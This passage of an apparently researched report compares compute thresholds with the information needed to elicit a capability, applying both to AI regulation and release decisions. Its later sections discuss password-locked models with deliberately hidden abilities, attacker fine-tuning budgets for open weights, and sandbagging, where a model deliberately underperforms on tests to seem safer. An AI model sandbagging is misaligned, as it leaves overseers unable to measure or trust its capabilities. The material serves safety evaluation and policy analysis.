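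If bits are proportional to examples, the requirement then falls by a factor of 100 between 10²² and 10²⁴, but only by 100^0.44, or 7.6, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. That leaves about 130,000 bits instead of 10,000. With unlimited compute, the requirement would level off near 27,000 bits, and a 10,000-bit prompt would never be enough. If α is greater than 1, the requirement could instead fall faster again as the loss approaches *C*. Several curves could therefore fit the same two measurements but give different predictions of whether a prompt will ever be enough. Measuring more models over a wider range would help decide between them.

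The counts are also usually upper bounds. If a new method cuts the count at 10²⁴ FLOP to 100,000 bits, a tenth of the earlier figure, but can't lower the older model's count, the line becomes steeper and reaches 10,000 bits at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about eleven months earlier than the original forecast if compute grows 30× a year. If the method instead cuts only the older model's count by a factor of ten, the line becomes flatter and doesn't reach 10,000 bits until 10²⁸ FLOP, 1.4 years later than the original forecast. Errors of this size are plausible, since one of the program lengths for SmolLM3 was more than a thousand times too long.

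For some tasks, such as reciting the shop's private list of product codes, more compute would hardly help. For a task that combines general reasoning with such facts, the information needed would fall at first and then level off at the number of bits in the facts. If a later training set included the list, the information needed would drop suddenly. A curve based on effective compute would not predict that drop, because effective compute measures average performance over many tasks.

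A forecaster also can't assume that bits in a prompt have the same effect as bits in an adapter. On MMLU, Snell and colleagues found that putting five worked examples in the prompt instead of none did not meaningfully change the loss at which models began to succeed. Adding eight trained vectors in front of the text also had almost no effect, but the smallest standard LoRA adapter changed that loss about as much as full fine-tuning. They note that prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples might have a larger effect. Until someone tests this, a curve measured by fine-tuning is a weak basis for predicting when people will be able to get a capability through prompting.

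Snell and colleagues add that their law may not apply to models with a different design or training method. They also say that fine-tuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as agent tasks. Forecasters are especially interested in these, but the law's four tests covered only questions with short or moderately long answers.

None of these studies fits a curve relating the number of bits to effective compute, and their models are far smaller than today's largest. By the six-FLOP rule, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 600 times as much. The emergence law's longest successful forecast reached only 4.3 times the compute of the models it was fitted to. A developer of frontier models could try the method across a much smaller gap in compute, since it already has checkpoints from its own runs and would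 need only modest datasets to fine-tune them.

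## Whether a low bit count shows that a capability was already there

Forecasts based on the information needed rely on the assumption that if a small addition is enough to produce an ability, the ability was already in the weights. The argument is that a message of *b* bits can specify at most 2^*b* adaptations, so a short message cannot contain a long list of facts or procedures. If school maths would take at least a million bits to program without a language model, and 4,358 bits are enough with one, the weights must have supplied over 99% of the total.

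This argument works only if no short program could do the task without the model, as is presumably true of school maths. Adding two numbers takes only a few characters of Python, so a short program that gets a language model to add may do the sum itself. A low count is also weak evidence of any ability if the target score is easy to reach. Even with random weights, Olmo 3 passed about a quarter of the instruction-following test IFEval.

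### A failed search does not prove absence

Measured bit counts are upper bounds, so a short addition might still bring out an ability after every attempt so far has failed. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as possessing a capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform well. A prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the ability. For example, it may ask the model to translate like a professional, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. Under this definition, a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt to show that a model lacks a capability.

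To find out how often a search misses an ability, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues hid an ability in models of about 7 billion parameters, then tested whether fine-tuning could find it without inside knowledge.

| Task | Good examples needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming and competition maths | Often just one | Most of the hidden performance |
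| Explaining errors in code | A few | Clear improvement, but short of the full level |
| MMLU exam questions | A few hundred | Most of the hidden performance |

The tasks differ less in how many bits they require than in how many examples. An answer to a question with four options carries at most 2 bits on average, so 300 such answers carry at most 600 bits, while a single worked solution may carry 100. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more examples because each of its answers is less informative than a full written response.

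The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. A model trained on a weaker model's answers outperformed the weaker model, but it never reached its own full hidden performance, however many answers the researchers used. When they had no good examples but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, provided the model's first attempts were not too poor. The researchers warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write the examples. Forecasters of frontier models are especially interested in such abilities.

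In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden abilities harder to bring out. Prompting still brought them out on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning brought them out in the harder models. A tester who relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that these models could not program.

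These tests may make the search look easier than it usually is. In a model built for the purpose, researchers know that the whole skill is present and working, whereas an ability picked up in ordinary training may be incomplete. Greenblatt and colleagues used artificial cases because researchers know of only a few natural ones. The tests also measure only how often a search misses an ability that is present. The best evidence on whether a low count can occur when an ability is absent comes from the random-label and pre-teaching controls in *Bits That Count*.

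### The added bits may only teach the format

A benchmark score depends on whether the model answers in the expected form as well as on whether it can solve the problem. Results from TinyLoRA, a method that trains a handful of numbers, show how large the effect of answer form could be. Morris and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 numbers. In another set-up, they trained the same model on harder problems and it reached 91.8%, up from a starting score of 88.2% taken from a different team's evaluation.

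The two final scores are less than a point apart, but one is a gain of 15 points and the other a gain of 3.6. If 88.2% is closer to what the unmodified model can do, about 12 of the 15 points came from differences in the set-up, such as the wording of the prompt or how the software extracted the answers. Training could have corrected such problems. It rewarded only exact matches to the correct answer, so the adapter could increase the reward by getting the model to put its answer where the checker would read it.

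Gains on harder tests were larger. With 13 trained numbers, the score rose from 64.6% to 74.6% on the competition problems in MATH500 and from 30.0% to 54.5% on AMC 2023, a school maths competition. Format seems less likely to explain a gain of 24.5 points. But the other team also supplied these starting scores, so part of the gain may again come from the set-up.

This objection weakens the claim that the model learned to reason from 208 bits, but it supports the claim that the ability was latent. If correcting the form of the answers is enough to reach 91%, the model must already have been able to solve most of the problems. In that case, the bit count measures how far the model was from the test's conventions, so a forecaster may learn little from it about how far the model was from having the skill.

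Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tried to separate the two. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on different numbers of examples and had GPT-4o classify its errors. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full 7,500. The total number of mistakes followed reasoning errors slightly more closely (*r*² = 0.98) than formatting errors (0.93). That difference is too small to mean much with only four stages of training to compare, so the levelling-off in formatting errors is better evidence.

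They also compared two training sets of 1,000 examples each. One was LIMA, carefully chosen examples of good chatbot answers released with the paper that proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. The other contained examples of the task itself.

| Test | After 1,000 chatbot examples | After 1,000 task examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 21% | 36% |

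A general conversational style was clearly not enough for maths. Yet GPT-4o preferred the chatbot-trained model's maths answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the task-trained model's in 0.24%, so a judge that responds to style could badly misjudge mathematical ability. The task examples also showed the model how to break a problem into smaller questions, which it may already have been able to do when prompted. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this possibility, saying that models either improve their reasoning or learn to apply it effectively.

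Another of their results shows that fine-tuning can raise a score without supplying the relevant facts. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training cutoff. The model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly before fine-tuning, and 32% after fine-tuning on multi-step questions that contained no information about these events. It may have guessed better, or it may have already known about some of the events despite the cutoff.

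### The model may have seen the benchmark

A model whose pre-training data included a benchmark's questions may already have learned the answers and need little further training to produce them. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility for Qwen, which needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama to reach the same performance. They cite a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, which argues that contaminated data makes some reinforcement learning results unreliable. With 100 trained numbers each, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74% on GSM8K and a Llama model of the same size averaged 60%. Morris and colleagues note that differences in design or in other parts of pre-training could also explain the gap.

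The adapter can't have memorised the test. Going from 76% to 91% means getting about 200 more of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions right. Even at 5 bits each, those answers would take about 1,000 bits, but the adapter holds only 208. However, the answers could already have been in Qwen's weights, with the adapter only making the model more likely to output them. The counting argument shows that most of the information came from the weights, but not whether it was a general skill or a list of answers.

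EDL cannot settle this either. Donoway and colleagues stress that it measures how much better a model predicts, regardless of whether the improvement comes from understanding, memorised answers or some statistical shortcut. To tell these apart, a tester needs new questions of the same kind. If the model scores just as well on questions written after its training ended, memorised answers cannot explain the score.

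Llama's results suggest that Qwen's possible exposure does not fully explain the low bit counts. A Llama model reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500 trained numbers, or 8,000 bits. That is many more bits than Qwen needed, but still about one kilobyte. A forecaster who used only Qwen models could therefore underestimate the bits a typical model needs by a factor of ten and still be right that the number is small.

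Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a checkpoint of the larger Olmo 3 model from before post-training, so the GSM8K training problems in its post-training data can't explain the 72.2% it reached with 4,358 bits. The pre-training text could still have included similar problems.

Training on practice problems is also different from training on the test. A student who has solved thousands of school maths problems has learned school maths, and a model trained on them may have too. Such training makes a low bit count less surprising, but the ability can still be real.

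### Scores keep rising with more data

Raghavendra and colleagues reject the idea that a few examples reveal everything a model can do. On maths, programming, instruction following and questions that combine several facts, they found that

score ∝ *D*^(1/*b*),

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *b* is a constant for each model and task. Suppose that *b* is 8 and that 100 examples give a score of 40%. The formula then predicts 53% for 1,000 examples and 71% for 10,000. (It must fail eventually, since no score can exceed 100%.) If each example carries 100 bits, these scores take 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million bits.

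Nathan Lambert also considers the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. But in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that most post-training does elicit what is in the base model. His team raised the average score of OLMoE, a small open model, from 35 to 48 by improving its post-training while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged. Datasets of up to 14.3 million examples have continued to improve maths scores, but he points out that most of the gain comes early in training. He rejects the hypothesis because post-training can bring out long chains of reasoning as well as change style.

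Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the target score. In the invented example, 10,000 bits are enough for 40% but not for 71%. This reconciles supporters and critics, but people can still choose a target after seeing the results. Almost any ability looks latent if the target is low enough, while almost none does if the target is the highest score anyone has reached. Researchers can't use a power law to choose the target, because it has no visible point where elicitation ends and teaching begins. To test whether an ability is latent, they should fix the score and the budget of bits before they measure.

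### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

TinyLoRA's result came from reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. They often test this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. If the original model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. Training that raises its success rate to 60% per attempt is a large practical improvement, but the model could already find the solution.

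Yue and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2025 and found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given only a few attempts, but that the base models solved more problems when given enough attempts. Morris and colleagues cite other work with similar findings. Rajani and colleagues concluded in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what is in the base model, and Yiping Wang and colleagues reported that year that a single training problem was enough in some settings. Lambert likewise describes the new behaviours of reasoning models as latent ones that training has reinforced.

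By contrast, Mingjie Liu, Diao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small model trained unusually long on varied tasks could solve some problems that its base model could not, however many attempts it got. Long training may therefore add something that short training does not.

Both kinds of evidence can mislead. A base model can succeed by luck if it gets enough attempts. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer 63% of the time. Such a success shouldn't be counted as a latent ability. A model that fails all of 256 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of about 1%. Repeated failure on many problems is better evidence that the ability is missing, but like any failed search, it can't prove it.

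Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a task has 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a billion attempts, so reinforcement learning on that task alone would almost never have a success to reward. If training on shorter tasks first raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the long task 21% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but nobody could realistically have found the complete solution by sampling from it.

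The training method alone does not show whether a capability was already there. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) argue that treating supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery is too coarse. The size of the update is sometimes more informative. TinyLoRA's 208-bit adapter cannot hold much new knowledge, so its gain must come almost entirely from what the model already contained. A long run that changes all the weights has no such limit, so results from tiny updates are weak evidence about leading models, whose developers spend far more on reinforcement learning.

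### Storing an update and finding it

A short update can be hard to find. There are 2^208 (about 4 × 10⁶²) possible 208-bit adapters, far too many to try one by one. Morris and colleagues found a good one by training on about 90,000 sampled solutions.

The compute for Morris and colleagues' search can be estimated with a few assumptions:

- The model has 7.6 billion parameters. Writing a solution takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and training on it takes 6. The second figure is slightly too high, because most of the weights stay frozen.
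- Each solution has either 300 tokens, a plausible length for school maths, or 4,096, the most that the experiment allowed. The estimate ignores the tokens in the questions.
- Pre-training took 6 FLOP for each of 7 billion parameters on each of 5.93 trillion tokens, or 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. These are the figures for the smaller Olmo 3, which stands in for Qwen2.5-7B because the two are about the same size.

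With solutions of 4,096 tokens, the search takes

90,000 × 4,096 × 8 × 7.6 × 10⁹ = 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Morris and colleagues also tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each for every adapter size. The last column of the table includes all 21 runs.

| Tokens per solution | Compute for one run | Share of pre-training, one run | Share of pre-training, 21 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.0007% | 0.014% |
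| 4,096 | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.009% | 0.19% |

Even the highest estimate of the search compute is 0.2% of the pre-training compute. That is too little to train a model to do school maths from scratch, so the amount of search compute is no reason to think the ability was missing. But the bit count greatly understates the compute used. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the weights can store about 27 billion bits, and the adapter's 208 bits are one part in 130 million of that. A single run with the longest solutions uses one part in 11,000 of the pre-training compute, a share about 12,000 times as large.

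Heavy computation can sometimes create an ability that was not there before, as it did for AlphaZero. Because task complexity ignores running time, a short program could in principle do the same with a language model by training it for years before it answers a question. The program's short length would then be poor evidence that the model already had the ability. A finished adapter is better evidence in this respect, because it can carry no more than 208 bits from the search into the model, however much compute the search used, and the model then uses its usual amount of compute per token.

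How long a search takes also depends on how quickly each attempt can be checked. Software can mark a school maths answer almost instantly. If each check took a day and only one could run at a time, 90,000 attempts would take almost 250 years, so an ability only 208 bits away could still be out of reach by this method.

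## What each view implies for release decisions and regulation

A regulator who trusts the compute view can choose which models to watch before their training begins, and lawmakers have mostly used compute as their measure. A regulator who takes the information view has to wait for a finished model and then find out how little someone would need to add to make it dangerous. One who relies on past scores would set a limit on measured performance. One who takes the reconciling view would focus on the training data, because removing text about a hazardous subject reduces what a model learns about it but hardly changes the compute.

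### The compute rules in late 2026

Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, version including the July 2026 amendments). Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), the July amendments postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose models in place.

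The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies the threshold. Compute above the threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can rebut with benchmark results or with forecasts of them from scaling laws. The provider cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

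California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a threshold ten times higher. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same threshold and, according to Davis Polk, the same counting method. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York act does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

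| Rule | Training compute | Other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, general-purpose model | Over 10²³ FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Provider can contest it |
| EU, modifier becomes a provider | Over a third of the original model's | Indicative, not a fixed rule |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | More duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
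| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | More duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |

The larger Olmo 3 model, trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, counts as a general-purpose model in the EU but is below the other thresholds. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below the American thresholds. Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is above them all.

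New York originally planned to rely more on compute. The earlier text of its law defined a large developer partly by having spent over $100 million on compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs to acquire similar abilities (distillation), if the compute for this cost more than $5 million. The legislature then replaced the spending test with a revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports, and adopted California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also includes a revenue test.

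A company's revenue shows whether it can afford more paperwork, but is a poor guide to what its models can do. A start-up with little income could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and have fewer duties than a large company with a weaker model. The stated intent of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is that developers take care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, which neither compute nor revenue measures directly.

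### Why lawmakers count operations

The main advantage of compute is that it lets a regulator learn about a model months before anyone can test it. Developers have to reserve chips before a large run, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission.

The calculation is also simple. The Commission accepts the six-FLOP rule, or an estimate from hardware:

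compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of the peak achieved.

In one example, the Commission assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP takes 5.6 million chip-hours, or about 23 days on 10,000 chips. A run of that size is deliberate, and the developer will have bills and usage records for it.

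Providers may estimate compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. Counts of the information needed are far less certain, since one published program length was more than a thousand times too long. A company could reasonably object to a law that put it in a stricter class because of a number that another laboratory might cut by a factor of 100 the next month. Compute also doesn't depend on test scores, so neither the model nor its developer can lower it by deliberately producing a bad score.

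The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It chose compute because it considered a precise list of capabilities unworkable, and it says it will keep looking for other criteria that are easy to apply.

If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the total. Compute used for failed experiments doesn't count, even if the researchers learned from them how to train the final model. When a model is distilled from a parent model, the compute used to train the parent doesn't count either.

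Suppose the developers of the larger Olmo 3 wanted to distill a frontier model with 2 trillion parameters, trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They have it write 100 billion tokens of private training text, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and train their own model on the result:

| Step | Compute (FLOP) | Does it count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the frontier model | 5 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Original pre-training of the smaller model | 10²⁴ | Yes |
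| Writing the training text | 4 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Training on that text | 2 × 10²² | Yes |

The total is about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventh of the systemic-risk threshold. The smaller model may have gained a lot from the larger one's training, but the total includes less than a third of a percent of the compute used for that training.

### What the thresholds miss

In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. It had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a press report on an internal note. Article 51 allows the Commission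 to change the threshold without a new law to reflect better algorithms or hardware.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which models it is meant to cover. Suppose 10²⁵ FLOP was the right threshold for a leading model in 2023, and two and a half years have passed. If leading developers' compute grew 5× a year, a threshold meant to cover only the leading models should have risen by a factor of 56, to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But if algorithms improved by the central estimate of 6× a year, developers could match the 2023 model's abilities with only 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A threshold meant to cover every model with those abilities should therefore have fallen by a factor of 88, making it about 5,000 times lower than the threshold for leading models.

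The AI Act's definition suggests that the threshold should rise as models improve, because high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission confirms that this is not a fixed level. But many hazards don't depend on how advanced other models are. If a certain level of help is enough for someone to make a pathogen, that help remains dangerous when newer models can do more. Raising the threshold would spare providers of models that are no longer advanced from the stricter rules, but it would also exempt more models that can give that level of help.

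Training compute also excludes the compute users later use on repeated attempts at a problem. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 suggest that post-training can improve a model more than a larger training run would.

### The one-third rule for modifications

On the information view, the weakest compute rule is the one for companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission considers such a company to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes these cases as exceptional.

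Under the six-FLOP rule, training the same *N* parameters on *d* new tokens takes 6*Nd* FLOP, and the original run on *D* tokens took 6*ND*, so the modification passes the limit when *d* is more than a third of *D*. For the larger Olmo 3, the limit is about 1.8 trillion new tokens. If a model was trained on 41 trillion tokens, a company modifying it could train it on almost 14 trillion more before becoming a provider.

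The experiments with small updates used far less compute than this. The run that raised Qwen2.5-7B from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 numbers took at most 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the earlier estimate. By the six-FLOP rule, pre-training this model on 18 trillion tokens took about 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and a third of that is at least 12,000 times the compute of the run. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered a hidden programming ability with one good example. The skills in both cases were harmless, and in the second case researchers had hidden them on purpose. But a rule based on compute would treat an equally small change the same way if it unlocked a dangerous skill.

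The limit, a third of the original model's training compute, also rises with the scale of the original training run, though the evidence so far suggests that better models need fewer examples or trained parameters to reach a given score. The Commission defends a relative limit by arguing that training on a fixed amount of data takes more compute in a larger model. That would justify making the limit proportional to the number of parameters, but not to the number of tokens in the original run, which also determines training compute.

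Still, a much lower limit would turn thousands of small companies into providers, most of them for harmless changes. The Commission wants a company that makes a large modification to take responsibility for systemic risk because the original provider could not reasonably foresee such a change. This reasoning suggests that the duty to foresee the effects of smaller changes fits better with the original provider, which could meet it by measuring how much information those changes require.

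This only works if the original provider must assess systemic risk, which is usually not required for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Below that threshold, providers of free and open-source models are also exempt from some documentation duties. The exemption is a reasonable way to support research, but it means the EU requires the least information about models that anyone can download and modify.

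### When companies test their models

Developers have used compute to schedule their own tests. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set the interval at every doubling of effective compute.

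The time limits covered the risk that people would invent better ways to use a finished model. The model's compute stays the same when this happens, so a schedule based only on compute would never require a second test. If effective compute grows 30× a year, it quadruples in about five months, so Anthropic's two triggers would have been reached at similar intervals.

The longest successful forecast from Snell and colleagues' emergence law also covered about a fourfold increase in compute. A company that fine-tuned its checkpoints at each assessment might therefore get some warning of the next one's results, though the forecasts failed badly just beyond that range.

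Anthropic has since rewritten its policy around Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. A Risk Report can draw on any of the quantities in question, including how easily someone could modify the model, whereas a compute trigger can only determine when a model is assessed.

### The information needed as a release margin

*Bits That Count* recommends its measurements for designing safety evaluations. Default scores can't distinguish a model with a latent dangerous ability from one without it, since both may fail the test.

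Vergara-Browne and colleagues provide a definition that a developer could turn into a release rule. They call a model (*b*, *d*)-adaptable to a task if some program no longer than *b* bits gets it to score at least *d*. For a hazardous task, the developer would want to establish that the model is *not* adaptable within the means of the people it worries about:

1. Choose the hazardous task, or a safer stand-in for it, and the score that would be dangerous.
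2. Estimate how many bits an attacker could supply. Someone who can write or collect 10,000 worked solutions, at 100 bits each, has a million bits.
3. Search for the smallest addition that reaches the score, using prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
4. Release the model only if the smallest addition found exceeds the attacker's budget by a safety factor. With a factor of 1,000, the count would have to be above a billion bits.

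The safety factor is necessary because the search gives only an upper bound on the bits needed, and a safety case needs a lower bound. A low count is therefore good evidence against a release. A more thorough search might turn a high count into a lower one, so a high count is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough.

The size of the factor should depend on how the developer releases the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the search as methods improve, limit fine-tuning or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things, so the margin has to cover every method people will invent while the model is still in use. Nobody seems to have measured how fast the information needed falls for a fixed set of weights.

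Published additions make this worse. An update of 100,000 bits is a 12.5-kilobyte file. Finding it may take skill, chips and months of work, but anyone who downloads it later needs none of these. For open weights, the relevant attacker is therefore the most capable person willing to share the result, even if the developer mainly worries about someone with few resources.

OpenAI ran a test in this spirit before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers and fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared it with other open models and with OpenAI's closed model o3. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. It may have been slightly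 better than other open models in biology, but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially advance the frontier, and released gpt-oss.

This was a much better test than asking the unmodified model dangerous questions, and OpenAI could put far more effort into it than most attackers could. But it measured the score reached with a fixed amount of effort, and the release rule above depends on how much effort it takes to reach a given score. OpenAI could have measured both by recording how performance rose with the amount of training. A model that reaches its highest score after a handful of examples is easier to misuse than one that needs the whole training programme, even if both end up below o3.

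### When a failed attack is reassuring

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what a developer must assume when it treats its own testers' best result as an upper limit on risk. The paper considers the risk from people who modify or prompt a model separately from the risk that the model itself behaves differently once in use.

For the first danger, the testers must be at least as capable as the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors may well be more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might use a model. This comparison only holds for a deployment that does not change. If the model is on a secure server, the developer can repeat the tests whenever better methods appear. With open weights, the testers would have to stand in for everyone who will ever work on the model, and Redwood Research thinks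 they probably cannot stand in for the whole machine learning research community.

The second danger includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly in a test to seem safer. Fine-tuning can remove this, but only if three things hold:

- The model also sandbags on the training tasks. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, the model might sandbag on only one of the other five.
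- The training penalises bad performance. Human demonstrations may fail to do so if the model could do better with a strategy that no human would use.
- The training method works. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model could avoid ever trying its best strategies, so training would have no success to reward.

Redwood Research makes an argument for optimism similar to the information view. If the test differs only slightly from real use, little information separates the two, so a few training examples may be enough to make the model perform as well in the test as it would in real use. The argument is presented as plausible, not established, and it would fail for abilities that training can't easily reach, such as skills that a future model picks up over a month of work.

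These conditions affect bit counts directly. A sandbagging model could seem to need 10 billion bits when it needs only one short instruction. A larger safety factor would not reliably fix this, because the error has no obvious limit. Developers can test their methods on models with deliberately hidden abilities, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, but Redwood Research points out that a model that sandbags without being trained to might underperform in a different way. Redwood also thinks current models are not capable of well-targeted sandbagging, though developers would need to reassess this for each new generation.

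### Two models on either side of the threshold

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one developer trains model A with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a lot of technical text. Another trains model B with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP after carefully removing material on a hazardous subject from the training data. Both models score no better than guessing on a test of that subject. The smallest addition the developers find that raises the score to a dangerous level is 10⁵ bits for A and 10¹⁰ bits for B.

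| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | No | Yes |
| California and New York thresholds | Below | Above |
| Default score on the hazardous test | Chance | Chance |
| Smallest addition found | 12.5 kilobytes | 1.25 gigabytes |
| Worked solutions, at 100 bits each | 1,000 | 100 million |
| Work, at one hour per solution | Half a year for one person | 50,000 years for one person |

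The compute rules flag only B, and both models would pass a rule based on default scores. A is the urgent case if models are judged by how much information they need to gain the capability, because one determined expert could write A's training data in six months. This is especially true if A's developer plans to publish the weights.

The ranking is fairly robust. Even if B's count were 1,000 times too high, B would still need 100,000 solutions, which would take one person 50 years of work to write. An attacker could have another model write them, but an attacker with access to such a model would have little need for B.

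The compute rules should still cover B. Its developer measured only one hazard, and a model with 40 times A's compute probably has many abilities that nobody thought to test. B may need only a few bits for some of them. In *Bits That Count*, teaching a related skill first lowered the information thresholds by a factor of 10 to 100, so the developer could also lower the count for the measured hazard later by post-training B on a neighbouring subject. The count of 10¹⁰ bits therefore supports releasing only the version that the developer measured.

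The EU could deal with A under existing law. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, and Article 51 allows it to assess capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", which could include fine-tuning tests. These tests would need little compute. If A has 32 billion parameters, training it once on 1,000 solutions of 200 tokens each takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or a minute or two on one H100 at the Commission's assumed speed. The expensive parts are writing a hazardous dataset, keeping it secret and finding people qualified to judge the results.

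A regulator could therefore use a compute threshold to decide which developers must report before training. It could use short fine-tuning tests to decide which finished models need more attention, including open-weight models below the threshold. The table shows when each quantity becomes available.

| Quantity | When it is known | Decisions it can serve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Before training, to within about 30% | Who must notify a regulator; which runs to monitor; how to plan inspections |
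| Effective compute | Roughly before training, and better once benchmark scores are in | When to repeat a full assessment; when to review a legal threshold |
| Information needed | After training, for one checkpoint and one task, as an upper bound; for future models only by an untested forecast | Whether to publish weights; whether to offer fine-tuning; how much safety margin to require |
| Past scores | For existing models after testing, for future ones by extrapolation | Whether a model is among the most advanced; whether it is dangerous as released; when to prepare for the next generation |
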